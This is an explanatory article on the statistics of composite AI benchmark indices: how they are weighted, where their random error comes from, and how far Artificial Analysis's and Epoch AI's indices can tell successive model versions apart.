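# Whether composite benchmark indices can tell successive AI model versions apart

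## What an index score measures and what a tie can mean

On 3 September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's new language model scored 61 points on the Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A day later, the company released a revised version of its index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

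The Intelligence Index is a composite index, a single score that combines the results of several benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and buyers use benchmark scores to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Whether a composite index can tell one version of a model from the next depends on the size of its random error and on how much information is lost when many results are combined into one number.

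### Tasks, repeats and index points

A task is one question or assignment in a benchmark, and a repeat is one of several attempts by the same model at the same task. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item" for a task and "trial" for an attempt. It also notes that some people call a set of tasks an evaluation and others call it a benchmark.

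The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. For benchmarks with several repeats, Artificial Analysis divides the number of successes by the total number of attempts. A benchmark of 70 tasks with three repeats has 210 attempts, so 132 successes give a score of 63%.

The benchmarks included in a composite index are called its component evaluations. The current Intelligence Index, version 5.0.1, is a weighted average of scores on nine benchmarks. One of these, Terminal-Bench-Science, counts for 15% of the index and consists of 70 scientific tasks that the model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

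Because the index is weighted, a percentage point on a component evaluation adds only a fraction of an index point. A model that gains ten percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science gains 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 index points. Gaining one index point through that benchmark alone takes about 6.7 percentage points, or between four and five more of its 70 tasks. Through a component with a weight of 5%, it takes 20 percentage points. A one-point lead on the index could therefore come from a large improvement in one area or a slight one everywhere, and the index score alone is not enough to tell which.

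Artificial Analysis describes its index as a synthesis of overall language model intelligence. In *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook that applies the methods of psychological testing to AI, Truong and Koyejo (2025) distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and people accept it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. Suppose one model gets 86% on a broad multiple-choice exam and another gets 84%. Before calling the first model more capable, Truong and Koyejo want to know what ability the exam reflects, whether it is one ability or several, whether the ranking would survive a change of questions, and how much of the gap is noise. Statistics can help considerably with the last two questions. Whether there is one ability or several is harder to establish, and the question is pressing for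 a composite index because its designers deliberately mix office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

### The standard error of a score

Truong and Koyejo use a model from classical test theory in which a test score is a true score plus random error. The true score is the average the test taker would get over many hypothetical repetitions of the test. The standard error is the typical size of the random error.

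Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate it for language models. Miller assumes that the tasks in a benchmark are a random draw from an unlimited pool of similar tasks. If the draws are independent and every answer is simply right or wrong, then a score p on n tasks, with one attempt at each, has the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that solves 44 of 70 tasks scores 63%. The formula gives a standard error of √(0.63 × 0.37/70) = 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it would take four times as many, or 280.

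A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. In the example that is 11.3 points each way, or roughly 52% to 74%. The 95% means that if testers repeatedly drew 70 fresh tasks and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. NAAIMES lists standard errors and confidence intervals among the things evaluators should report. Miller observed in 2024 that ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks mostly lacked them.

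The unlimited pool of tasks is a fiction, and Miller presents it as one. Benchmark designers choose tasks for their difficulty and quality. For example, CritPt v2, a component of the current index, uses a hard subset of 40 problems from a set of 70, not a random sample. But the fiction fits how people use the scores, because they mostly want to know how a model would do on work of that kind rather than on those particular 70 science tasks.

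### Two sources of random error

Chance can make a score too high or too low in two ways. The benchmark may happen to contain tasks that suit the model particularly well or badly, which is task-sampling noise. The model may also do better or worse than usual on those tasks in a given run, which is run-to-run noise. This happens because language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

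Let p_i be the model's chance of solving task i on any one attempt. For n tasks with k repeats each, the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, is

Var = (1/n) [Var(p_i) + mean(p_i(1 − p_i))/k]

The term Var(p_i) stands for task-sampling noise. It measures how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task. If every task were equally hard for the model, the designers' choice of tasks would not matter, and the term would be zero.

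Run-to-run noise depends on mean(p_i(1 − p_i)), where p_i is the model's chance of solving task i. For a single task, p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance of one attempt. It is zero when the model always or never solves the task, and largest when p_i is 50%. Averaging k attempts divides this variance by k.

Repeating the same tasks does not reduce the part of the variance that comes from Var(p_i), because further attempts give no information about tasks outside the benchmark; only adding more tasks does. Miller derives this split from the law of total variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same split and calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance.

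With one attempt per task, the two terms always add up to p(1 − p), where p is now the average chance of success. Var(p_i) equals the mean of p_i² minus p², while mean(p_i(1 − p_i)) equals p minus the mean of p_i². The mean of the squares cancels and p − p² remains. That is why the simple formula needs no knowledge of the individual chances. The split starts to matter once there are repeats, as the example of 70 tasks and a 63% score shows:

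| How the model's chances are spread over the 70 tasks | Standard error, one attempt | Three repeats | Unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 63% chance on every task | 5.8 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Many tasks nearly always or nearly never solved, some in between | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 44 tasks always solved, 26 never | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The figures are in percentage points. The middle row uses a U-shaped beta distribution, which Wang found to fit the results of real models on real benchmarks well. With this distribution, the two sources contribute equally to the single-attempt variance. Three repeats cut the standard error by about a fifth, and no number of repeats brings it below 4.1 points.

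Miller warns against treating the 210 attempts as 210 separate tasks, because several attempts at one task are not independent evidence about the model's ability. Treating them that way would give 3.3 points under the simple formula, which is right only for the first row, where the model has the same chance on every task.

Making the model less random is another way to reduce run-to-run variation, but it can increase the variance that repeats cannot remove. Most models have a temperature setting that controls how much chance enters into their choice of words, and at zero the model gives its most probable answer. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions, where the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(p_i) is then 1/12 and the run-to-run term is 1/6. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes a certain success and every chance below it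 a certain failure. The run-to-run term falls to zero, but Var(p_i), the part that repeats cannot remove, triples to 1/4, so the total for a single attempt stays the same. In other cases, changing the temperature also changes the average score, so the tester gets a precise figure for a model that behaves differently.

Sometimes only the particular tasks matter, and task-sampling noise then drops out of the calculation. Wang's examples are a driving-theory test with a published list of questions and a famous unsolved problem. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of questions like them. For the middle row of the table, with three repeats, the standard error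 is 4.7 points for generalized accuracy and 2.4 for benchmark accuracy. NIST compared 22 models and noted that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. There can therefore be good evidence that a new version did better on these tasks but not that it is better at this kind of work, which is what people who quote an index usually mean.

The variance formula leaves out systematic shifts, such as a change of grader that lowers every mark. A language model that judges pairs of answers may very consistently favour whichever comes first. Truong and Koyejo point out that such a bias can look perfectly reliable in a statistical analysis, and more repeats will not average it away.

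### Three readings of a tie

Two versions of a model can tie on a composite index because they are equally capable, because the test is too coarse to separate them, or because gains in some areas cancel losses in others.

The strongest claim a tie can be taken to make is that the two models are equally capable. Taken literally, this is implausible, because models with different training are unlikely to have exactly the same true score. A more reasonable claim is that the difference is too small to matter. To support that, a tester needs a narrow confidence interval for the difference that lies close to zero.

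A test that is too coarse can produce the same tie. Wang gives the example of two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Even if both models answer with no randomness, the number correct has a standard deviation of 5 across different draws of questions, so chance could easily produce a gap of two. By the same arithmetic, if both models had scored 50, one could easily be two points better over the whole pool of questions. Rounding a published index to whole numbers makes it slightly coarser, since two models at 61 may differ by almost a full point before rounding.

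A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference and with every other value in the interval, so "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes confusing the two as one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that there is one but the sample was too small or too variable to detect it. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, can distinguish these cases. GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and a buyer who took their tie as proof of equal ability would have had little reason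 to pay the higher price.

Even with no random error, two versions can tie because gains on some components cancel losses on others. Suppose a new version gains 10 percentage points on a component evaluation with a weight of 15% and loses 15 points on one with a weight of 10%. The gain raises the index by 1.5 points and the loss lowers it by the same amount, so the versions tie. More tasks and repeats would only measure the tie more precisely, though the two versions would differ a good deal for anyone who used them. The tie also depends on the weights. With weights of 12.5% each, the new version would be about 0.6 points behind, and with weights of 20% and 5%, it would be 1.25 points ahead.

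However, a mixture of rises and falls among the components is weak evidence of cancellation. Artificial Analysis reported both rises and falls behind GPT-6 Astra's tie, but noise alone would produce such a mixture. If two versions had identical chances of success on each of the 70 tasks, spread as in the middle row of the table, with three repeats for each version, run-to-run noise alone would give the gap between their scores a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Across nine component evaluations, some scores would go up by a few points and others down, which would look much like a real trade-off. To show that gains and losses cancel, a tester has to find component gaps in opposite directions that are each large compared with their own standard errors.

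## How the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is computed

Artificial Analysis sorts the nine evaluations into four categories and gives each category a quarter of the total. The table shows version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026. In the last column, a rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.

| Category | Component evaluation | Weight | Tasks | Repeats | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
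| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office projects) | 15% | 91 | 1 | Language models apply a rubric and compare pairs of submissions, which gives an Elo rating |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | 5% | 657 | 1 | A program checks the outcome; partial credit |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 5% | 100 | 5 | A language model applies a rubric; every criterion must pass |
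| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% | 132 | 3 | Tests and a rubric with a language model as judge; partial credit |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at the command line) | 10% | 66 | 3 | Tests; every test must pass |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research at the command line) | 15% | 70 | 3 | Tests; every test must pass |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% | 40 | 5 | The benchmark's own grading server |
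| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual questions) | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | A language model sorts answers into four classes |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | A language model compares the answer with the correct one |

### From marks to a total

The grader first marks each attempt. In the two Terminal-Bench evaluations, an attempt succeeds only if it passes every test for the task. In GDP.pdf, an attempt must likewise meet every criterion for its task. The 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, or about 13 each.

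AutomationBench-AA and FrontierCode give partial credit. An AutomationBench-AA task has objectives and guardrails. The model scores zero if it breaks a guardrail, and otherwise its score is the share of objectives it completed. A FrontierCode attempt scores zero if it fails any check that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change, and otherwise it earns a weighted score on the rubric.

Partial credit can raise a score substantially. When AutomationBench-AA joined the index in September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra, although the model had fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows without breaking a guardrail. At a weight of 5%, the reported score adds 3.4 index points, while the full-completion rate would add 2.1.

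Artificial Analysis then averages the marks over all tasks and repeats, which gives a component score s between 0 and 1. Multiplying each score by its weight w and adding up the products gives the index:

Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀)

The sum has ten terms because AA-Omniscience contributes two.

The same calculation works by category. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language model designs, divides each benchmark's weight by 25% to get a score for each category, so that Coding is 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench. In early November, Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scored 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. The average of these scores is 26.05, and the model's official index score was 26.0.

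The formula also determines how much a single task adds to the index. If a model solves one more of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science in all three repeats, its component score rises by 1/70, or 1.43 percentage points, and the index rises by 0.15 × 1.43 = 0.21 points. Solving the task in only one of the three repeats adds 0.07 points. One more physics problem in CritPt, solved in every repeat, adds 0.25 points, so four more add a full point. One more correct answer in HLE-Diamond adds only 0.01 points.

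Individual tasks therefore have very unequal weights. Coding and Science make up half of the index with 308 tasks, while the other half has 4,848. This limits the precision of the total score, because half of it depends on small samples.

### The Elo rating from AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead of the percentage score that the formula uses. Elo ratings are fitted to the outcomes of head-to-head comparisons, and the gap between two models' ratings determines each one's expected chance of winning. On the conventional Elo scale, a model rated 80 points above another should win about 61% of their matches, whether the ratings are 1080 and 1000 or 1780 and 1700.

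The matches come from three kinds of grading. In two of them, a language model compares two submissions for the same task and picks the one with the better analysis or the better presentation, or calls a tie. The third uses a rubric of pass-or-fail checks on each submission, and Artificial Analysis converts the pass rates into artificial matches to include them in the same calculation. For each verdict, Artificial Analysis draws one judge from a panel of three models made by different companies, to reduce bias towards models from the judge's own family. The calculation also allows for unreliable judges. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting GPT-5.5, at medium effort, to 1000.

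To turn the rating into a component score, Artificial Analysis uses

s = (Elo − 500)/2000

and replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. A rating of 1000 becomes 0.25, which adds 3.75 index points at a weight of 15%. The highest rating when version 5 came out was 1812, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. That becomes 0.656 and adds 9.8 points.

An 80-point gain in Elo raises the component score by 0.04 and the index by 0.6 points. Raising the index by a full point takes about 133 Elo points, which on the conventional Elo scale means winning 68% of matches against the earlier version.

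The width of the range, 2000 points, acts as a second weight. If Artificial Analysis had chosen a range 1000 points wide, the same 80-point gain would have added 1.2 index points, with the stated weight still at 15%. Artificial Analysis chose both limits of the range and reserves the right to change them as models improve, so that the component continues to distinguish between models.

An Elo rating also depends on the other models in the comparison. Older models' ratings can shift when Artificial Analysis refits all the ratings to include matches with a new model. To keep old index scores stable, it freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model. The rating on the model's public page can still change, so Raschka copies the official total instead of rebuilding it from the components. A later shift of 40 Elo points would put a rebuilt total off by 0.3. Freezing also makes versions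 harder to compare, because two models released months apart have ratings from different fits.

### The two scores from AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and whether a model declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all 3,000 questions answered correctly, and has a weight of 10% in the index. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partial and unattempted answers. One minus this rate has a weight of 5%.

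Suppose a model answers 1,500 questions correctly and 900 incorrectly, and declines the other 600. Its accuracy is 50%, which adds 5 index points. Its hallucination rate is 900/1,500 = 60%, so the second term is 40% and adds 2 points, for a total of 7.

Suppose a new version guesses at the 600 questions that the old one declined and gets 120 of them right. Its accuracy rises to 54%, which adds 5.4 points to the index. But because it no longer declines any questions, every answer that isn't correct is wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100% and the second term adds nothing. The new version therefore scores 1.6 index points lower than the old one, even though it answers more questions correctly. A model that declined every question would get 5 points.

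Artificial Analysis also publishes a headline score for AA-Omniscience that subtracts points for wrong answers and counts refusals as zero. The index does not use this score, so multiplying it by 15% does not give AA-Omniscience's contribution to the index.

### Stated weight and real influence

A component's effect on a comparison between models depends as much on how far apart the models score as on its weight, so a component weighted at 15% can decide more or less than 15% of the outcome. If every model scored 90% on a component, it would add the same amount to every total and could not change the ranking, whatever its weight. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from the index in September 2026 because it had become saturated, meaning that leading models had little room left to improve.

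Two components with the same weight can contribute very different amounts to the gap between two models, as the scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published with version 5 on 27 October show. The components and weights were the same as in 5.0.1. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each have a weight of 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which led the index with 58 points, scored 46% on FrontierCode, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 28%. That difference of 18 percentage points adds 2.7 points to the gap between their index scores. On Terminal-Bench-Science, they scored 59% and 13%, which adds 6.9 points. The two models were 26 index points apart overall, so Terminal-Bench-Science accounted for about a quarter of the gap and FrontierCode for about a tenth.

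AutomationBench-AA separates models much less. In September, GPT-6 Astra was 6.3 percentage points ahead of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, although the two were 25 index points apart when version 5 came out. At a weight of 5%, that lead adds about 0.3 points to the gap between their index scores.

The gap between weight and influence is well known from composite indices of countries and universities. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who rates staff by the plain average of three scores, for publications, teaching and administration. Suppose the three are unrelated, but the publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the overall rating, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of these, which does not fit its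 own formula.) For unrelated components, the formula is

S_i = w_i² Var(x_i) / Σ w_h² Var(x_h)

Here x_i is the score on component i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all components. S_i is the fraction by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if component i were held fixed. Because the weights are squared, a component with three times the weight of another and the same variance has nine times the influence.

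However, benchmark scores are usually correlated, because models that are good at one kind of work tend to be good at others. In a second version of the example, all three scores have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. Teaching and administration now each have an influence of 66%, compared with 23% for publications. The figures add up to more than 100% because fixing one of the correlated scores also narrows the likely range of the other.

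The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats correlation between indicators as a possible sign of double counting. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science may be an example, because both consist of command-line work and use the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools and limits). Together they have a weight of 25%, and a version that only became better at using a terminal could gain on both. But the handbook also notes that correlation alone does not prove double counting, because two related indicators may still measure different things that both matter.

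An indicator's influence on a composite index can differ greatly from its stated weight. The 2009 Human Development Index, which ranks countries by health, education and income, gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%. Paruolo and colleagues found that all four had roughly equal influence, because countries that did well on one mostly did well on the others. They call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence.

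Across the whole field, from weak models to the leaders, scores on most components of the Intelligence Index probably rise together, so moderate changes to the weights would probably not alter the broad order. Two successive versions are much closer in ability, so their order depends on a few component gaps, each multiplied by its weight. A component that separates strong models from weak ones may not separate these two at all. Most open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, so it hardly separates the weaker models from each other.

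Designers can also change a component's influence without changing its weight. The full CritPt v2 benchmark has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 69% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, a gap of 8 percentage points. If both models always solve the other 30, the gap on the full set would be 4.6 points, so dropping the easy problems would increase the component's effect on this comparison by three quarters.

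Strict grading can stretch differences in the same way. Suppose a GDP.pdf task has 13 criteria, and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all 13 only 25% of the time. If it met each criterion 95% of the time, its score would roughly double, to 51%.

One remedy is to divide each component by its standard deviation across models before averaging, which makes the variances equal. The correlations between components would remain, and scores would shift whenever new models changed the standard deviations. Artificial Analysis uses plain percentages for everything except AA-Briefcase. This keeps the scale fixed, but each component's influence depends on how its scores vary and correlate across models.

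### For and against a single number

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not suit every use, but is confident that it compares language models more usefully than "any other metric in existence today". The company bases this claim partly on its choice of benchmarks. It favours long, realistic tasks, and 60% of version 5 comes from benchmarks with private tasks or answers, which developers cannot easily train their models on.

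There are also practical reasons to want one number. The OECD handbook lists several, including that a composite is easier to interpret than many separate indicators and makes progress easier to follow over time. A single score is also easier to compare with price. At the launch of version 5, GPT-6.1 Sol was within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task, and it would be awkward to make that comparison separately for each of nine benchmarks. Averaging several benchmarks also gives a score with less random error than most of the individual benchmarks have.

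Opponents of composite indices, whom the handbook calls "non-aggregators", would report the separate scores without combining them. Their main objection is that the weights are arbitrary. The handbook likewise describes weights as value judgements, whatever method produces them, and notes that equal weights can hide the lack of any empirical basis for choosing others.

The history of the Intelligence Index supports the objection. In January 2026 its four categories had equal weights. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index towards tasks in which a model works as an agent, setting the weights at 34% for agents, 24% each for coding and scientific reasoning, and 18% for general ability. In October it made the weights equal again. Applying the June weights to Mistral Large 4's category scores from November would raise its total from 26.05 to 27.2, a change of more than one index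 point from the weights alone.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to benchmarks with private test sets, to make the index harder to game. This is sensible if public benchmarks overstate what models can do, but it means that a benchmark with a larger weight does not necessarily test a more valuable skill.

The company's own indices for particular professions show how much the right weights depend on the user. Artificial Analysis bases the weights on how often each capability comes up in a field's work, and mostly reuses the components of the main index. AutomationBench-AA makes up 35% of the index for strategy and operations but 5% of the one for law, so a gain of ten percentage points on it adds 3.5 points to the first and 0.5 to the second. Neither index includes any of the coding or science benchmarks that make up half of the Intelligence Index, so two versions could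 tie on the main index for reasons that have nothing to do with a law firm's work.

The other main objection concerns compensation, in which gains on some components offset losses on others, so two quite different models can tie. In a weighted average, the weights determine how much one score offsets another. One percentage point on FrontierCode offsets exactly three on GDP.pdf, however good or bad the model already is at either. In the October scores, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 was four percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and four behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Both components have a weight of 15%, so the two gaps cancelled exactly, at 0.6 index points each.

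In a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, strong scores make up less for weak ones. For Mistral Large 4, the geometric mean of the four category scores is 23.7, lower than the ordinary average because the scores are uneven. Ten more points in Science, its weakest category, would raise the geometric mean by 3.6, while ten more in Knowledge Work, its strongest, would raise it by only 1.3. Either gain would raise the ordinary average by 2.5. The geometric mean has a drawback for hard benchmarks, though, because a zero on any component makes the whole index zero.

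Counting only which model leads on each component removes compensation altogether. It also discards the size of every lead and may not produce a clear winner. When version 5 of the index came out, six different models each led at least one of the nine evaluations.

The handbook says an index can be worthwhile without objectively correct weights, provided that its makers are open about how they built it and users can break it down into its components. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and component scores, so readers can test how much the weights matter for a particular pair of models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, and moving five percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would cut that lead by 0.4 index points. Since both totals are rounded, the unrounded lead could be anything from just above zero to almost two points. If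 it is less than 0.4 points, this change of weights would reverse the order.

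## Indices that fit a statistical model instead of averaging

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, fits a formula to whatever benchmark results exist to estimate how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is. A weighted average only works if every model is run on every benchmark and someone chooses the weights, but the ECI requires neither. At launch, Epoch AI advertised that the index could compare models even if they had never been run on the same benchmark.

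### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the benchmarks in the index, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

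Suppose model A has taken only benchmark X and scored 75%, while model B has taken only benchmark Y and scored 40%. Y may be harder, so these scores alone don't show which model is better. Now suppose an older model took both and scored 60% on X and 20% on Y. If both slopes are 0.1, the formula puts the older model 4.1 points above X's difficulty and 13.9 points below Y's, which makes Y 17.9 points harder than X. Model A's 75% puts it 11.0 points above X. Model B's 40% puts it 4.1 points below Y, or 13.9 above X. B is therefore 2.9 points more capable than A, despite its lower score.

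The result depends heavily on the older model. If it had scored 25% on Y instead of 20%, a difference of two tasks on a 40-task benchmark, A and B would tie. In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so a single odd result matters less. But many combinations of model and benchmark have no result. An earlier Epoch AI data set had 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations.

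The formula does not fix the scale. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty changes no expected score, and neither does doubling all the distances between them while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and places everything else relative to them.

The fit determines each benchmark's weight in the ECI, so nobody has to choose the weights. Epoch assumes that scores on a benchmark scatter around the curve, with a standard deviation σ_b for models near 50%. If the benchmark's difficulty and slope a_b were known exactly, one result near 50% would determine a model's capability with a standard error of 4σ_b/a_b. With a scatter of 10 percentage points, that is 1.9 ECI points for ARC-AGI and 5.0 for WeirdML. Weight is proportional to the inverse square of the standard error, so ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML. For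 a model expected to score 90%, the standard errors rise to 3.2 and 8.3, so a benchmark automatically loses weight as models saturate it.

These indices assume a single underlying capability. Epoch AI found that different benchmarks mostly rank models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This is good evidence for a common factor across the whole field of models, but two successive versions could still differ mainly in something else.

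Epoch also treats the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that any such scale measures AI capability. The dispute matters less for comparing two close versions than for long-run trends, because stretching the scale changes the size of a gap but not which version is ahead.

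### What Epoch's intervals cover

Epoch publishes a 90% interval with each score. It changed how it calculates these intervals on 4 November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) presents the new method, which is meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models.

The new method starts with wide, flat ranges of possible capabilities and difficulties. It then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that fit the observed scores well come up more often. A model's ECI is its average capability over these draws, and its interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

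These intervals reflect more than chance in the choice of tasks. The fit uses one score per model and benchmark, and estimates each benchmark's reliability from the scatter around its curve. That scatter includes run-to-run noise, task-sampling noise, differences in test set-up and a model's particular strength on one benchmark. The intervals also widen when few results link a benchmark to the others.

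They don't cover the possibility that the formula itself is wrong, for instance because models have several capabilities rather than one. They also don't correct for developers who tune their models to particular benchmarks or report only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems, and reduces the second by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

Epoch's method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of cutoff could matter because, with a slope of 0.1, a model expected to score 99% is 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while one expected to score 99.9% is 69 points above it. A model's other results will limit how far this raises its estimate, but the choice of cutoff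 has nothing to do with how well the model did.

The two anchors have no interval, because Epoch rescales every draw to put them at exactly 130 and 150. Their uncertainty moves into the intervals of all the other models, where it can make the gaps between models look less certain than they are. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the estimated distance between the anchors were 5% too large, correcting it would raise GPT-6 Astra to 167.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 163.7, but would widen the gap between them only from 4.0 to 4.2.

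### Successive versions on the Epoch index

The table shows four pairs of versions from data that Epoch AI published in August 2026, before the change of method. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Earlier version | Later version | Gap | Error correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024: 129.3 (127.0–133.3) | GPT-4.1: 137.5 (135.3–142.0) | 8.3 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5: 149.6 (146.6–155.9) | Claude Opus 4.6: 155.6 (152.3–163.1) | 5.9 | 0.52 |
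| GPT-5.4: 156.2 (153.7–163.8) | GPT-5.5: 158.6 (156.4–165.9) | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.7: 156.3 (153.5–163.9) | Claude Opus 4.8: 158.3 (154.6–165.9) | 2.0 | 0.96 |

Only the first pair has intervals that don't overlap. Overlap is a poor test of a difference, though, partly because the errors in two scores may move together. If their correlation is r, the standard error of the gap is

SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

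The last column gives the value of r above which the gap would be significant at the 5% level. This value is approximate because the calculation estimates each standard error from the width of the interval and treats the lopsided intervals as symmetric.

The intervals for the strong models all reach six to eight points above the score but only two to four below. The interval for GPT-5, one of the anchors, is lopsided in the same way in these data, running from 147.3 to 156.3. A likely explanation is that the top of the scale could be more stretched out than the central estimate implies, which would raise all the strong models together. The lopsidedness therefore suggests that the correlation is high.

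GPT-4.1 was therefore clearly ahead of GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. To tell the versions apart in the other two pairs, the correlation would have to be above 0.9, which can't be checked from separate intervals. The new method makes the check easy in principle, because one can compute the gap between the two versions in each draw and count how often it is positive.

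When releases are frequent, the gaps between their scores should be small. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, so at that rate the gap should have been about 1.9 points, and it was actually 2.4.

Scores also change after publication, because Epoch refits everything when new results come in. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 161 points, one ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the August data, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0. Comparing scores published at different times is even riskier if the method has changed in between. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, and in November Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The ten-point gap is large relative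 to any of the intervals above, but some of it could come from the new method.

### Effort settings and several capabilities

The ECI gives each AI model one score, even if Epoch has tested it at several effort settings. In the August data, GPT-5.5 has the same score at low effort as at its highest setting. Epoch's earlier data set scored the settings separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 with up to 32,000 reasoning tokens and 138.1 without extended reasoning. That 4.4-point gap is larger than the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But GPT-5 scored 0.4 points lower at high effort than at medium.

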